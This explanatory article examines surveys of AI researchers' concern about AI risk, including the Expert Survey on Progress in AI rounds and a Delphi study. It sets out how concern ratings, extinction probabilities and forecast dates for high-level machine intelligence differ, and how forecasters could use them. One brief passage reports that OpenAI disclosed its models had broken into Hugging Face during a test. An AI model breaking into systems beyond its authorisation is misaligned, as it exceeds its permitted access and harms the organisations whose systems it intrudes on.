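# Expert concern surveys and their use in AI timeline and impact forecasts

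## What the surveys record and what the forecasts calculate

Expert concern surveys record how much people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) worry about its effects and how likely they think a catastrophe is. AI forecasts estimate when machines will reach a given level of ability, or how they will affect lives, the economy and institutions. Surveys and forecasts often draw on the same experts, but their results are hard to combine because a forecast can leave out the events that worry those experts.

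*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports both concern ratings and forecasts from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. This was the third round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a fourth round, conducted in December 2024. In the 2023 round, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven AI scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. Of these respondents, 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses.

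In the same round, 1,714 respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. They were instructed to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A pandemic from an engineered virus would be such a disruption if it were bad enough to stop research. So a researcher could call that scenario an extreme concern and, in the same survey, estimate a date on the assumption that it would not happen.

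### Concern, probabilities and dates

A concern rating is a respondent's answer about a described scenario on a verbal scale, with options such as "substantial" or "extreme". Grace and colleagues point out that respondents might rate a scenario highly because it seems especially disastrous, especially likely, or both, and that their results cannot show which.

A probability of harm applies to one particular event, and small changes in wording change the event. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the public record of the survey, lists three questions about extinction, each given to different people. One asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", another for the probability of human inability to control advanced AI causing that outcome, and the third repeated the first with a limit of 100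 years. In a separate question, nearly all respondents assumed that machines of the kind described above will exist at some point, then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad".

The dates come from two questions whose definitions look almost the same. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when every occupation could be fully automated, with machines doing the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

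*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), misreads the FAOL date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which the survey's wording rules out. (Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and the researchers then checked it.) Grace and colleagues think some respondents may have read the question that way too. The HLMI question also includes the instruction about undisrupted science, which the FAOL question lacks, and respondents reach the FAOL question after estimating when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers.

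### Timeline forecasts and impact forecasts

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated capability. An impact forecast is a quantitative estimate of AI's effect on lives, the economy or institutions. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability exists, then organisations deploy it, then society changes measurably. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

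Forecasters have several ways of producing these numbers:

- Expert surveys collect dates and probabilities directly, in separate rounds, as ESPAI does, or from a standing panel, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).
- Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold combine the predictions of many participants and reward accuracy through scoring rules or market winnings.
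- Trend extrapolation extends a measured series into the future, for example the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own.
- Compute-based models estimate how much computing power human-level ability would take, often with the human brain as the yardstick, and project when developers will have that much.
- Economic models relate output, wages or growth to the share of work that machines can do.
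- Scenario analysis works through one possible course of events in detail, sometimes with no probability attached.

The first four mostly produce timelines and economic models mostly produce impact forecasts, but some models cover both. GATE, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a forecast of AI capability with an economic model of automation.

Modelled risk is the probability or size of harm that a forecast or model contains. If a calculation has no term for a harm, the modelled risk of that harm is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. An economist who estimates AI's effect on wages and leaves out engineered pandemics has a modelled risk of zero for pandemics, but may still worry about them. A very low figure can mean that someone estimated the harm and found it small, while a zero often means that nobody estimated it. Anyone comparing expert concern with modelled risk has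 to find out which of these happened.

The 2047 date for HLMI is a conditional forecast because respondents were told to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. Grace and colleagues include this condition in their abstract, but Sarma and colleagues give the date without it in their summary. Without the condition, readers can easily mistake the date for a forecast that already allows for wars, pandemics and AI disasters. A forecast that does allow for them would require estimates of how likely such disruptions are and how long they would last.

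### Medians, means and conditions

A survey's headline figure can depend heavily on how an analyst summarises the answers. Suppose five experts are asked how likely HLMI is to cause a catastrophe, assuming it will exist, and they answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16%.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, here 5%. The mean is the sum divided by the number of answers, here 80% divided by five, or 16%. Most of the difference comes from one expert who answered 60%. If that expert had said 30%, the mean would fall to 10% and the median would stay at 5%. Whether the mean gives a few high answers too much weight or the median gives them too little depends on whether those experts know something the others don't.

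All five answers are conditional probabilities: each is the chance of one event given that another happens. To find the plain probability of a catastrophe from HLMI, an analyst multiplies by the chance that HLMI arrives at all:

P(catastrophe from HLMI) = P(HLMI) × P(catastrophe, given HLMI)

If the analyst puts the chance that HLMI arrives this century at 50%, and counts only catastrophes that follow from it, the experts' median falls from 5% to 2.5% and their mean from 16% to 8%. A journalist could quote any of these four figures as the experts' view of the risk without making an arithmetical error.

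Writers on timelines also use "median" in another sense. The 2047 date comes from pooling, which combines several people's probabilities into one. Half the respondents gave the number of years within which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI; the rest gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047. Sarma and colleagues call this a median estimate. It is the median of the pooled distribution, which may differ from the date the middle respondent would have named.

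### Five routes from a survey answer to a forecast

The most direct way to use a survey answer in a forecast is as a parameter, a number in the model's equations. Take an imaginary economic model in which HLMI raises output by 10% if all goes well, and add a catastrophe that would cut output by half. If the probability of catastrophe is the five experts' median of 5%, the expected change in output is 0.95 × 10% − 0.05 × 50%, a gain of 7%. With their mean of 16%, it is 0.84 × 10% − 0.16 × 50%, a gain of 0.4%. The same answers therefore produce a large gain or almost none, depending on whether the modeller uses the median or the mean. The modeller also had to choose the size of the catastrophe, because the experts did not supply it. A rating of "extreme concern" would have to be converted into a number before the model could use it.

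A modeller could also use the surveys in a timeline forecast, by turning a probability of catastrophe into a yearly chance that research stops. At 0.5% a year, the chance of getting through twenty years without a stoppage is about 90%, so a forecast that ignored this risk would be somewhat too confident about any date that far out. The conversion only works if the survey question sets a time limit, because a yearly rate can't be calculated from a probability without one.

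A scenario planner can leave each scenario as it is and use the survey to decide how much weight to give it. The ESPAI question about five outcomes is suitable because its answers already add up to 100%. But the question covers outcomes "in the long run", so a planner with a ten-year horizon would have to guess how much of the "extremely bad" share falls within the decade. Sarma and colleagues are wary of arguing over precise probabilities. They want governments to prepare for plausible and consequential scenarios, as defence planners do, without waiting for agreement on how likely each one is. That is sensible advice, but a planner with a limited budget still has to decide which scenario gets more money, which is hard to do without some rough weighting.

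Modellers can also leave survey answers out of a model and use them to check its output. Suppose a modeller estimates the probability of each step on the way to a catastrophe, multiplies these together and gets 0.1%, while surveyed experts give a median of 5%. The fifty-fold gap is as much a reason to look for a fault in the survey as for a missing pathway in the model. Grace and colleagues note possible faults in their own survey: the respondents know AI but have no known special skill at forecasting, and changes in question framing can shift the answers substantially. Agreement between model and survey would be reassuring only if the two were independent. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them into the same errors.

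Concern ratings are most useful when a modeller is still choosing which harms to model. A rough ranking is enough for that and doesn't have to be converted into probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a survey that puts questions to experts over several rounds) with 272 participants, collected two kinds of data that could guide the choice. Experts rated the severity, vulnerability and likelihood of risks within their own expertise, and all of them picked, from a list of 24, the three risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. A modeller who uses the picks may choose different harms from one who uses the severity ratings. The study suggests that the picks may partly reflect how salient a risk is to people outside the relevant specialism, in which case the ratings are the better guide. It also suggests that experts may be weighing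 something the severity scale misses, which would make the picks the better guide.

Concern can change what forecasters are trying to predict without any modeller's involvement, because worried people act on it. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned in September 2026 with a warning about the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek rendering of a Bloomberg article, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he was open to slowing the company's development, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slowdown. It also quotes Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, who saw safety becoming an increasingly immediate constraint on the development of leading models.

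One resignation and two statements of intent do not change a timeline by themselves. Concern alone does not explain them either, since they followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. But if the companies did slow down, extrapolating from earlier years would give too early a date, and concern would be part of the reason.

Sarma and colleagues describe a similar loop for forecasts. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the whole industry planned around.

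This loop makes concern hard to score afterwards. If experts expressed deep worry, governments and companies responded, and no catastrophe followed, that would not show the experts had been wrong. The loop also risks double counting. A respondent who expects society to react may already have lowered her probability of catastrophe to account for it, so a modeller who adds a separate term for pauses and regulation could count the reaction twice.

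The gaps between stated concern and modelled risk might come from how questions are worded, who is surveyed, assumptions such as science continuing without disruption, or harms that nobody has modelled. Whether the concern should count as evidence about the future may well depend on how a forecast uses it. A rating of "extreme concern" can be far too vague to use in a calculation and still be a good reason to build a model of engineered pandemics.

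## What AI researchers have said about risk since 2016

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asking much the same questions each time. It contacted people who had recently published at certain leading venues and for whom it could find working addresses. The first two rounds covered two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The third round added four more venues, and the fourth used the same six. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, gives the results of the fourth.

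| Answers collected | Invitations | Responses | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Median chance of an extinction-level outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 (two venues) | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 | 5% (five-outcome question) |
| 2022 | 4,271 (two venues) | 738 (17%) | 2059 | 2164 | 5% (general question) |
| 2023 | 18,459 (six venues) | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 | 5% (general question) |
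| 2024 | 19,874 (six venues) | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 analysed | 2042 | 2098 | 10% (general question) |

The largest shift in the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from 2059 to 2047, happened over the same fourteen months in which AI Impacts began inviting researchers from more venues. The new venues may account for some of the shift. But OpenAI also released ChatGPT during those months, and the date moved another five years earlier in 2024, when the venues did not change.

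The response rate has halved since 2016. In the fourth round, AI Impacts also discarded 472 of the 2,052 responses because, as Portfolio reports, they came from people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds names. The answers were well over eighteen months old when they were published, so they don't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

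To fit in more questions, AI Impacts shows most of them to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so nobody answers the whole questionnaire. Its director, Katja Grace, explains this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the method from October 2025. Nearly everyone answered the questions they were shown, including some version of the extinction question, but critics took the small numbers beside some questions to mean that most people had skipped them. Random assignment also lets AI Impacts test the effect of a question's wording. If two randomly chosen groups get different wordings of the same question and their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is responsible.

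### The probability of extinction

The 2016 AI Impacts survey had no separate question about extinction. The closest was a question about five long-run outcomes, for which the median probabilities were 20% for extremely good, 25% for on balance good, 20% for neutral, 10% for on balance bad and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". These add up to only 80% because each median was taken separately, so the 5% is not part of a single forecast.

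When AI Impacts repeated the question in 2022, the median answer was again 5%, but answers varied widely. About a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and 48% put it at 10% or more.

Respondents to the direct question estimate the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species, without being asked to assume HLMI. In 2023, the median answer from 1,321 researchers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In December 2024, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Portfolio also reports the fourth round's answers to all three versions of the question together. Among these 1,489 respondents, the mean was 18.2%, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

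Those last figures indicate that the mean is higher than the median largely because roughly a quarter of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at around 50%. Suppose the 49% who answered below 10% averaged 3%, and the 25% who answered between 10% and 25% averaged 14%. Together they would contribute about 5 points to the mean of 18.2%. The top 26% would have to contribute the other 13 points, so their average answer would be about 51%. The averages for the lower groups are guesses, but any reasonable guesses give a similar result.

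Respondents' preference for round numbers helps explain why the median doubled between 2023 and 2024 while the mean rose by only two points. Many people answer 5% or 10%, and few answer anything in between. If the share of people at 10% or above climbs from a little under half to a little over half, the median jumps from 5% to 10%, even though most respondents may hardly have changed their minds. The statement "researchers' estimate of the risk doubled" is therefore true of the median but gives a poor idea of what happened. The mean, however, can hide a real shift among moderate respondents, because it barely changes when they move from 5% to 10%.

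The 18.3% figure covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and AI Impacts did not ask respondents to divide their answer between the two. A researcher who thinks that people will survive but permanently lose control of their future would give a high answer to this question and a low one to a question about extinction alone.

### How much the wording matters

In 2023 AI Impacts asked about half its respondents the general question and asked most of the others either the version about losing control of advanced AI or the one with a 100-year limit. Respondents who got the loss-of-control version gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, both higher than for the general question.

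The narrower event received the higher estimate, but it cannot be more likely than the broader one, because any extinction caused by humans failing to control an advanced AI system is also an extinction caused by AI advances. Each person saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But the two groups were random samples of the same researchers, and with hundreds of people in each, a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. The most likely reason is that people find an event easier to imagine, and so more probable, when the question tells them how it might happen.

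The version with the time limit gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. Answers should be lower for a shorter period, and they were slightly lower. Either respondents expect most of the danger within the century, or they gave little thought to the time limit.

Across the versions of the question asked in 2023, Grace and colleagues found that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts summarized this as "a third to a half", which is fairer than quoting any one of the percentages. The median that year was 5% or 10% depending on the wording, a difference as large as the whole reported change in the general question from 2023 to 2024. The 2024 figure of 51% combines all three versions, so it should not be compared with the 2023 result for one version.

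The effect is far larger for dates. In the 2024 round, researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2098, a difference of 56 years between two questions about seemingly the same achievement. All the progress in AI between 2016 and 2024 moved the HLMI date by 19 years, about a third as much.

Grace and colleagues say they are puzzled that respondents put FAOL decades after HLMI. An occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, Zvi asked whether respondents really expected AI that is better than people at everything to exist for generations while jobs still could not be automated. Almost certainly, few of them do. Different people answered the two questions, and the FAOL group had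 just considered a list of occupations, which may have reminded them how much a job such as surgery involves. The HLMI group was also told to assume undisrupted science, though it is hard to believe that this alone explains a gap of half a century.

The form of the date question has a smaller effect. Respondents' answers consistently imply later dates when they are given years and asked for probabilities ("fixed-years", in AI Impacts' terms) than when they are given probabilities and asked for years ("fixed-probabilities"). AI Impacts averages the two groups, which produces a date in between, but the averaging gives no reason to think that date is correct.

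The forecast dates also depend on the statistical method. In the 2016 round, the median respondent put a 50% chance of FAOL 100 years away, while the pooled distribution reached 50% after 122 years. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces a second analysis of the 2023 answers, by Tom Adamczewski, with open-source code that lets anyone try other methods on the same data. Better statistics can show how much of a date is due to curve-fitting, but not whether the HLMI group's or the FAOL group's forecasts were more accurate.

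### What worries researchers, and what they want done

More respondents were highly concerned about the spread of false information than about AI systems with the wrong goals, which is a different order from the one newspaper headlines suggest. In December 2024, 83% thought that AI making it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. 77% thought the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, as did 69% to 72% about dangerous groups making powerful tools, authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and worsening inequality. The shares were much lower for the two scenarios closest to the extinction question, at 46% for powerful AI systems with the wrong goals and 43% for such a system causing a catastrophe.

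In 2023 the figures for false information and manipulation were 86% and 79%. Concern about the most feared scenarios therefore fell slightly in the year when the median probability of extinction doubled. Neither change is large, given what a doubled median means, but anyone who used the concern ratings in place of the probabilities would get the direction of change wrong.

In 2023, at least a third of respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in each of the eleven scenarios, a high share for people who build the technology. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

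AI researchers are almost evenly divided on how fast AI should develop. AI Impacts asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, 34% chose a faster rate, 29% the current rate and 34% a slower one. In 2023, about 38% had chosen faster and 35% slower. The small shift between the two rounds was mostly at the cautious end, where the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

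The question is about what would make a person hopeful, not whether a government should impose a slowdown, and someone might favour a slower pace but distrust every means of bringing it about. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey, published in November 2026, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. This may be a marked change from the even split of 2024, given what happened in the meantime. But slowing a handful of frontier projects is a narrower proposal than slowing the whole field, and a researcher in medical imaging could easily support the first and oppose the second.

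There is much more agreement about safety research. In the fourth round, 72% wanted it to have more or much more priority than it had at the time, compared with 47% in 2016. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a separate 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 68% said the same. That survey defined safety broadly and included making systems "more robust, more trustworthy", which few engineers would oppose. The rise since 2016 is still striking because each group was comparing against the priority safety research had at the time, and safety research grew a great deal over those years.

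### Do the questions assume the danger?

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take part in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024), he objected that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe in an existential risk. Some questions told respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which many researchers do not take for granted, and he thought almost any answer to these could be used to support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had carefully analyzed the risks before putting a number on them. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions about extinction did not specify how it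 would happen.

Grace replied in the same article that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. The article also raised AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has come to see AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace answered that opinions within AI Impacts vary more than people think, and that she had written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

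Dietterich is right about the five-outcome question. A respondent who thinks HLMI has only a 20% chance of ever existing must set that doubt aside when answering, so her percentages overstate her worry by a factor of five if quoted without the condition. The 2016 questionnaire also supports his criticism. Three of its questions included an excerpt from an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous, which is a poor way to get unprompted opinions. The excerpt did not persuade everyone, though. Half the respondents thought a related argument, that AI could set off an "intelligence explosion" by improving itself, was unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% thought it was likely to be.

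The objection has less force against the direct extinction questions. They do not assume HLMI, and anyone who considers the idea absurd can answer zero. But simply raising the subject may push answers up. Someone who has never thought about extinction and is asked for its probability may write 5% because zero seems arrogant. Van Erven's complaint has its own problem here. The version that named a mechanism, loss of control, produced higher answers, so a more detailed questionnaire might well have produced higher estimates.

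Grace's reply settles whether the subject is worth a survey, but not how much the questions themselves produce the concern they measure. AI Impacts uses several wordings, which shows how much answers vary between them. But all of the wordings mention extinction, so comparing them cannot show the effect of mentioning it.

### Who does not answer

The other main criticism is the low response rate, which was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. A commenter on AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results argued that a 15% response rate could hide a serious bias if the people who care most about AI risk are also the most likely to fill in a questionnaire about the future of AI. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she had ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't do extra work for strangers. She suspected that the respondents would be more junior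 than the field as a whole. She also pointed out that the six venues do not include the main conferences on AI and ethics.

Grace answers in the FAQ that the procedure was designed with this in mind. AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach, so it did not choose whom to invite. The invitation was vague about the topic, and payments and repeated reminders were meant to bring in people with no special interest in it. In 2023 the team also looked up details of many researchers who had not responded, and found that most of the groups it compared had responded at similar rates.

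These are sensible precautions, and many surveys of experts take fewer. A vague invitation does a lot to prevent the worst kind of self-selection, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates. The organisers of an event on AI existential risk at Harvard University asked the audience an adapted version of the general extinction question. Before the event began, the average answer was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The first possible reason the organisers list is that the audience had chosen to come. Others include the changed wording, the use of broad answer bands and the two years between the surveys.

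Still, comparing respondents and nonrespondents by career stage or region cannot detect a difference of opinion between people who are otherwise alike. Dietterich stayed out of the survey because of his views on its subject, but in a table of demographic details he would look like any other senior academic who was too busy. How many others did the same is unknown, which matters a great deal when the response rate is low. Of the respondents in 2024, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. If only 30% of nonrespondents would have said so, the share among everyone invited would be about 32%. If nonrespondents are more worried than respondents, the true share is above 51%, and having a large number of respondents does not narrow this range.

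### Two surveys that asked differently

In a survey published in 2025, researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", which avoided suggesting an answer. Only about 3% named existential risk, and the figure was about the same in universities and in industry. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the survey team's own account, concludes that researchers tend to see today's AI as a normal technology and worry about who uses it, how they deploy it and what harm may follow.

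This result can be consistent with a survey in which half the respondents give extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance, because the London team asked only for each person's greatest worry. A person can think a catastrophe 10% likely and still name misinformation, because it is happening now or because she sees it in her own work. Such answers are to be expected from AI Impacts' concern ratings, in which nearly twice as many respondents were seriously concerned about false information as about AI with the wrong goals. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Responsible AI UK notes that a larger group wrote about the control or "alignment" of future advanced AI, that is, whether it will do what people intend. AI Impacts treats loss of control as one route to extinction, so some of that larger group would probably have given a substantial probability if AI Impacts had asked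 them.

Grace compares the two surveys in the FAQ and considers her own method stronger. The London survey had about 50% more respondents than the 2023 ESPAI round, but its response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for ESPAI. She also criticises it for reporting no attempt to measure the bias this might cause and for excluding a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Her point about the response rate is fair, though ESPAI's own rate has since fallen to 10%. Her objection to the exclusions is less convincing because AI Impacts removed 23% of responses from the fourth ESPAI round, even if it had a good reason to do so. In any case, a difference between the questions is a much more plausible explanation for the London result than a selection effect strong enough to turn 50% into 3%.

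Between August and October 2024, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked roughly 1,000 AI experts living in the United States a still milder question. It published the results in 2025. Portfolio reports that 56% of these experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. Pew asked for an overall verdict, and the 2023 ESPAI answers show that such a verdict reveals little about how experts see the worst case. The result therefore doesn't prove that experts aren't worried, although commentators sometimes cite it as proof. Pew would count a researcher who expects AI to make the United States healthier and richer as an optimist, even if that researcher also saw a 10% chance that AI ends in disaster for humanity and so belonged to the worried half in AI Impacts' survey.

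## What a concern rating measures, and why it is not a probability

For each scenario in AI Impacts' concern question, respondents choose one of four answers: no concern, a little, substantial or extreme. Grace and colleagues say the question asked how much concern each scenario "deserved" in the next thirty years, so the answer is partly a judgement about how people ought to react. Someone who picks "extreme" may mean that the event is likely, soon or neglected by others, that it would be terrible, or that somebody should act.

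### Same box, different reasons

Two survey respondents, Anna and Ben, could both tick "extreme concern" for AI letting dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses, yet have different risks in mind. Anna is thinking of how likely an attack is, and sees a 30% chance, over thirty years, of one that kills 5,000 people. Ben is thinking of how bad an attack could be, and sees a 0.5% chance of a pandemic that kills a billion. Anna's event is sixty times as likely, but multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives 1,500 expected deaths for Anna and 5 million for Ben. A timeline forecaster would need Ben's estimate, since an attack on the scale Anna imagines would hardly interrupt AI research, but could not tell the two respondents apart by their ratings.

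Now suppose they agree on the size and probability of the attack, but Anna expects it within three years and Ben around 2050. A forecast for 2030 should include Anna's risk and almost none of Ben's. The question also lets respondents consider dangers beyond its thirty years. Someone who fears an attack in 2080 could answer that it deserves no concern yet, or extreme concern now because defences take decades to build.

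People who assign different probabilities to a risk can also give it the same concern rating because they disagree about how neglected it is. Anna might put the chance of an attack at 20% and tick "extreme" even though governments are spending heavily on defences, while Ben puts it at 2% and ticks "extreme" because he thinks hardly anyone is working on them. A researcher who finds the public too alarmed might also choose a milder answer to offset that alarm, without thinking the danger any less likely. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 AI researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

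Finally, a concern rating may express a wish for action. Anna might think an attack very unlikely but tick "extreme" because checking orders for synthetic DNA is cheap and she wants governments to require it. Ben might think an attack likely but see no way to prevent it. If concern meant a wish for action, he should have chosen a lower rating.

AI researchers seem to separate the importance of a problem from the value of working on it. In the 2023 survey, 54% said that Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want" pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think that working on this problem today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Most of them did want safety research to have more priority, so their support for action depended on which action they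 were asked about.

### Multiplying probability by severity

In both 2023 and 2024, researchers were more likely to express substantial or extreme concern about false information than about a catastrophe caused by an AI system with the wrong goals. This is hard to explain if concern is probability multiplied by severity. Suppose false information were certain to kill a million people over the next thirty years, through riots and refused vaccines. A 1 in 8,000 chance of human extinction would then warrant equal concern, because one 8,000th of eight billion deaths is also a million. The median answer to the general extinction question in 2023 was 5%, which is 400 times higher than 1 in 8,000.

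The two questions cover different periods, which could explain part of the ranking, but this is a sufficient explanation only if researchers think almost none of the danger falls before the 2050s. That is hard to believe when their pooled forecast gives HLMI an even chance by 2047. The concern question covers thirty years and the general extinction question has no time limit, so a respondent could consistently give extinction a 5% chance and expect nearly all of the danger to come later. But the version of the extinction question with a 100-year limit also had a median of 5%. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, 1.5% falls in the first thirty years, which is 120 million expected deaths. Some of the 5% is for permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone, but even if that accounted for nine-tenths of it, 12 million expected deaths would remain.

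AI Impacts' headline figures are the shares of respondents who chose "substantial" or "extreme", so they measure how many people are worried, not how much harm each person expects. If nine out of ten respondents expect false information to do moderate damage and four out of ten expect AI to kill a hundred million people, false information could get 90% and the AI catastrophe 40%. The scale also stops at "extreme", so a respondent who thinks one scenario is a thousand times worse than another may have to give both the same rating. Focusing on the more extreme ratings doesn't make them convertible to probabilities either. When Grace and colleagues order the eleven scenarios from most to least extreme concern, false information still comes first, and the catastrophe from an AI with badly set goals comes seventh. That scenario does not mention extinction, so some respondents may have pictured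 something much smaller.

Grace and colleagues suggest that concern ratings may depend heavily on how likely people think a scenario is. In 2023, 47% of their respondents were seriously concerned about near-full automation leaving most people economically powerless. In public polls the same year, 50% of YouGov's respondents were concerned about AI replacing jobs, and 68% of Harvard CAPS/Harris's were concerned about mass unemployment. Grace and colleagues think their more extreme scenario may have scored lower because people considered it less likely. But mass unemployment is surely worse than the replacement of some jobs, and a larger share of respondents were concerned about it. The three surveys also sampled different groups, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

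The multiplication does show that an analyst can't recover researchers' probabilities by dividing their concern by the number of possible deaths. Researchers may care about the loss of trust and democracy as well as deaths, or give extra weight to harm they can already see. They may also have written 5% without quite believing it, in which case the low concern rating would be the more honest answer. An analyst can't tell from the ranking alone whether they believed the 5%.

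### The Delphi study

A better comparison would use probabilities and concern ratings from the same group, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* did in a survey that began in September 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Of the 272 participants, 163 came from 826 trackable invitations, and the rest volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. The researchers acknowledge that experts who volunteered may be more worried than others in the field.

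For each risk in their own fields, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who put 15 points on "catastrophic" was giving that outcome a 15% probability by 2030 and spreading the other 85% over the lesser outcomes. In October and November, the experts saw the panel's earlier answers, with anonymous reasons for them, and could revise their own. In all, 214 people completed all three rounds, and between 34 and 163 rated each risk.

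Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy or privacy. In the business-as-usual scenario, where organisations and governments continue their current practices but add no safeguards specific to AI, the panel's average probability of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. A second scenario assumed "pragmatic mitigations", meaning practical and cost-effective ways to reduce the risks. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, using the study's published averages.

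| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Catastrophe by 2030, with mitigations | Experts naming it among their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | Outside the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% | Outside the top five |

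These probabilities are less startling given how the survey defines catastrophe. The researchers set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. At that rate, losses would pass $50 billion in five years, half the new threshold. An expert who added up losses over the whole period could therefore give a high probability of catastrophe without imagining any deaths. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The researchers also warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks above or below 10%. They did not ask for the probability that at least one of the catastrophes would happen.

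The experts' top concerns are much more spread out than their probabilities might suggest. If each expert had picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%, only about twice that share. Disinformation and influence came third at 22.1% and the loss of a shared reality fourth at 21.6%, although neither is among the five most severe risks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern and twentieth by severity.

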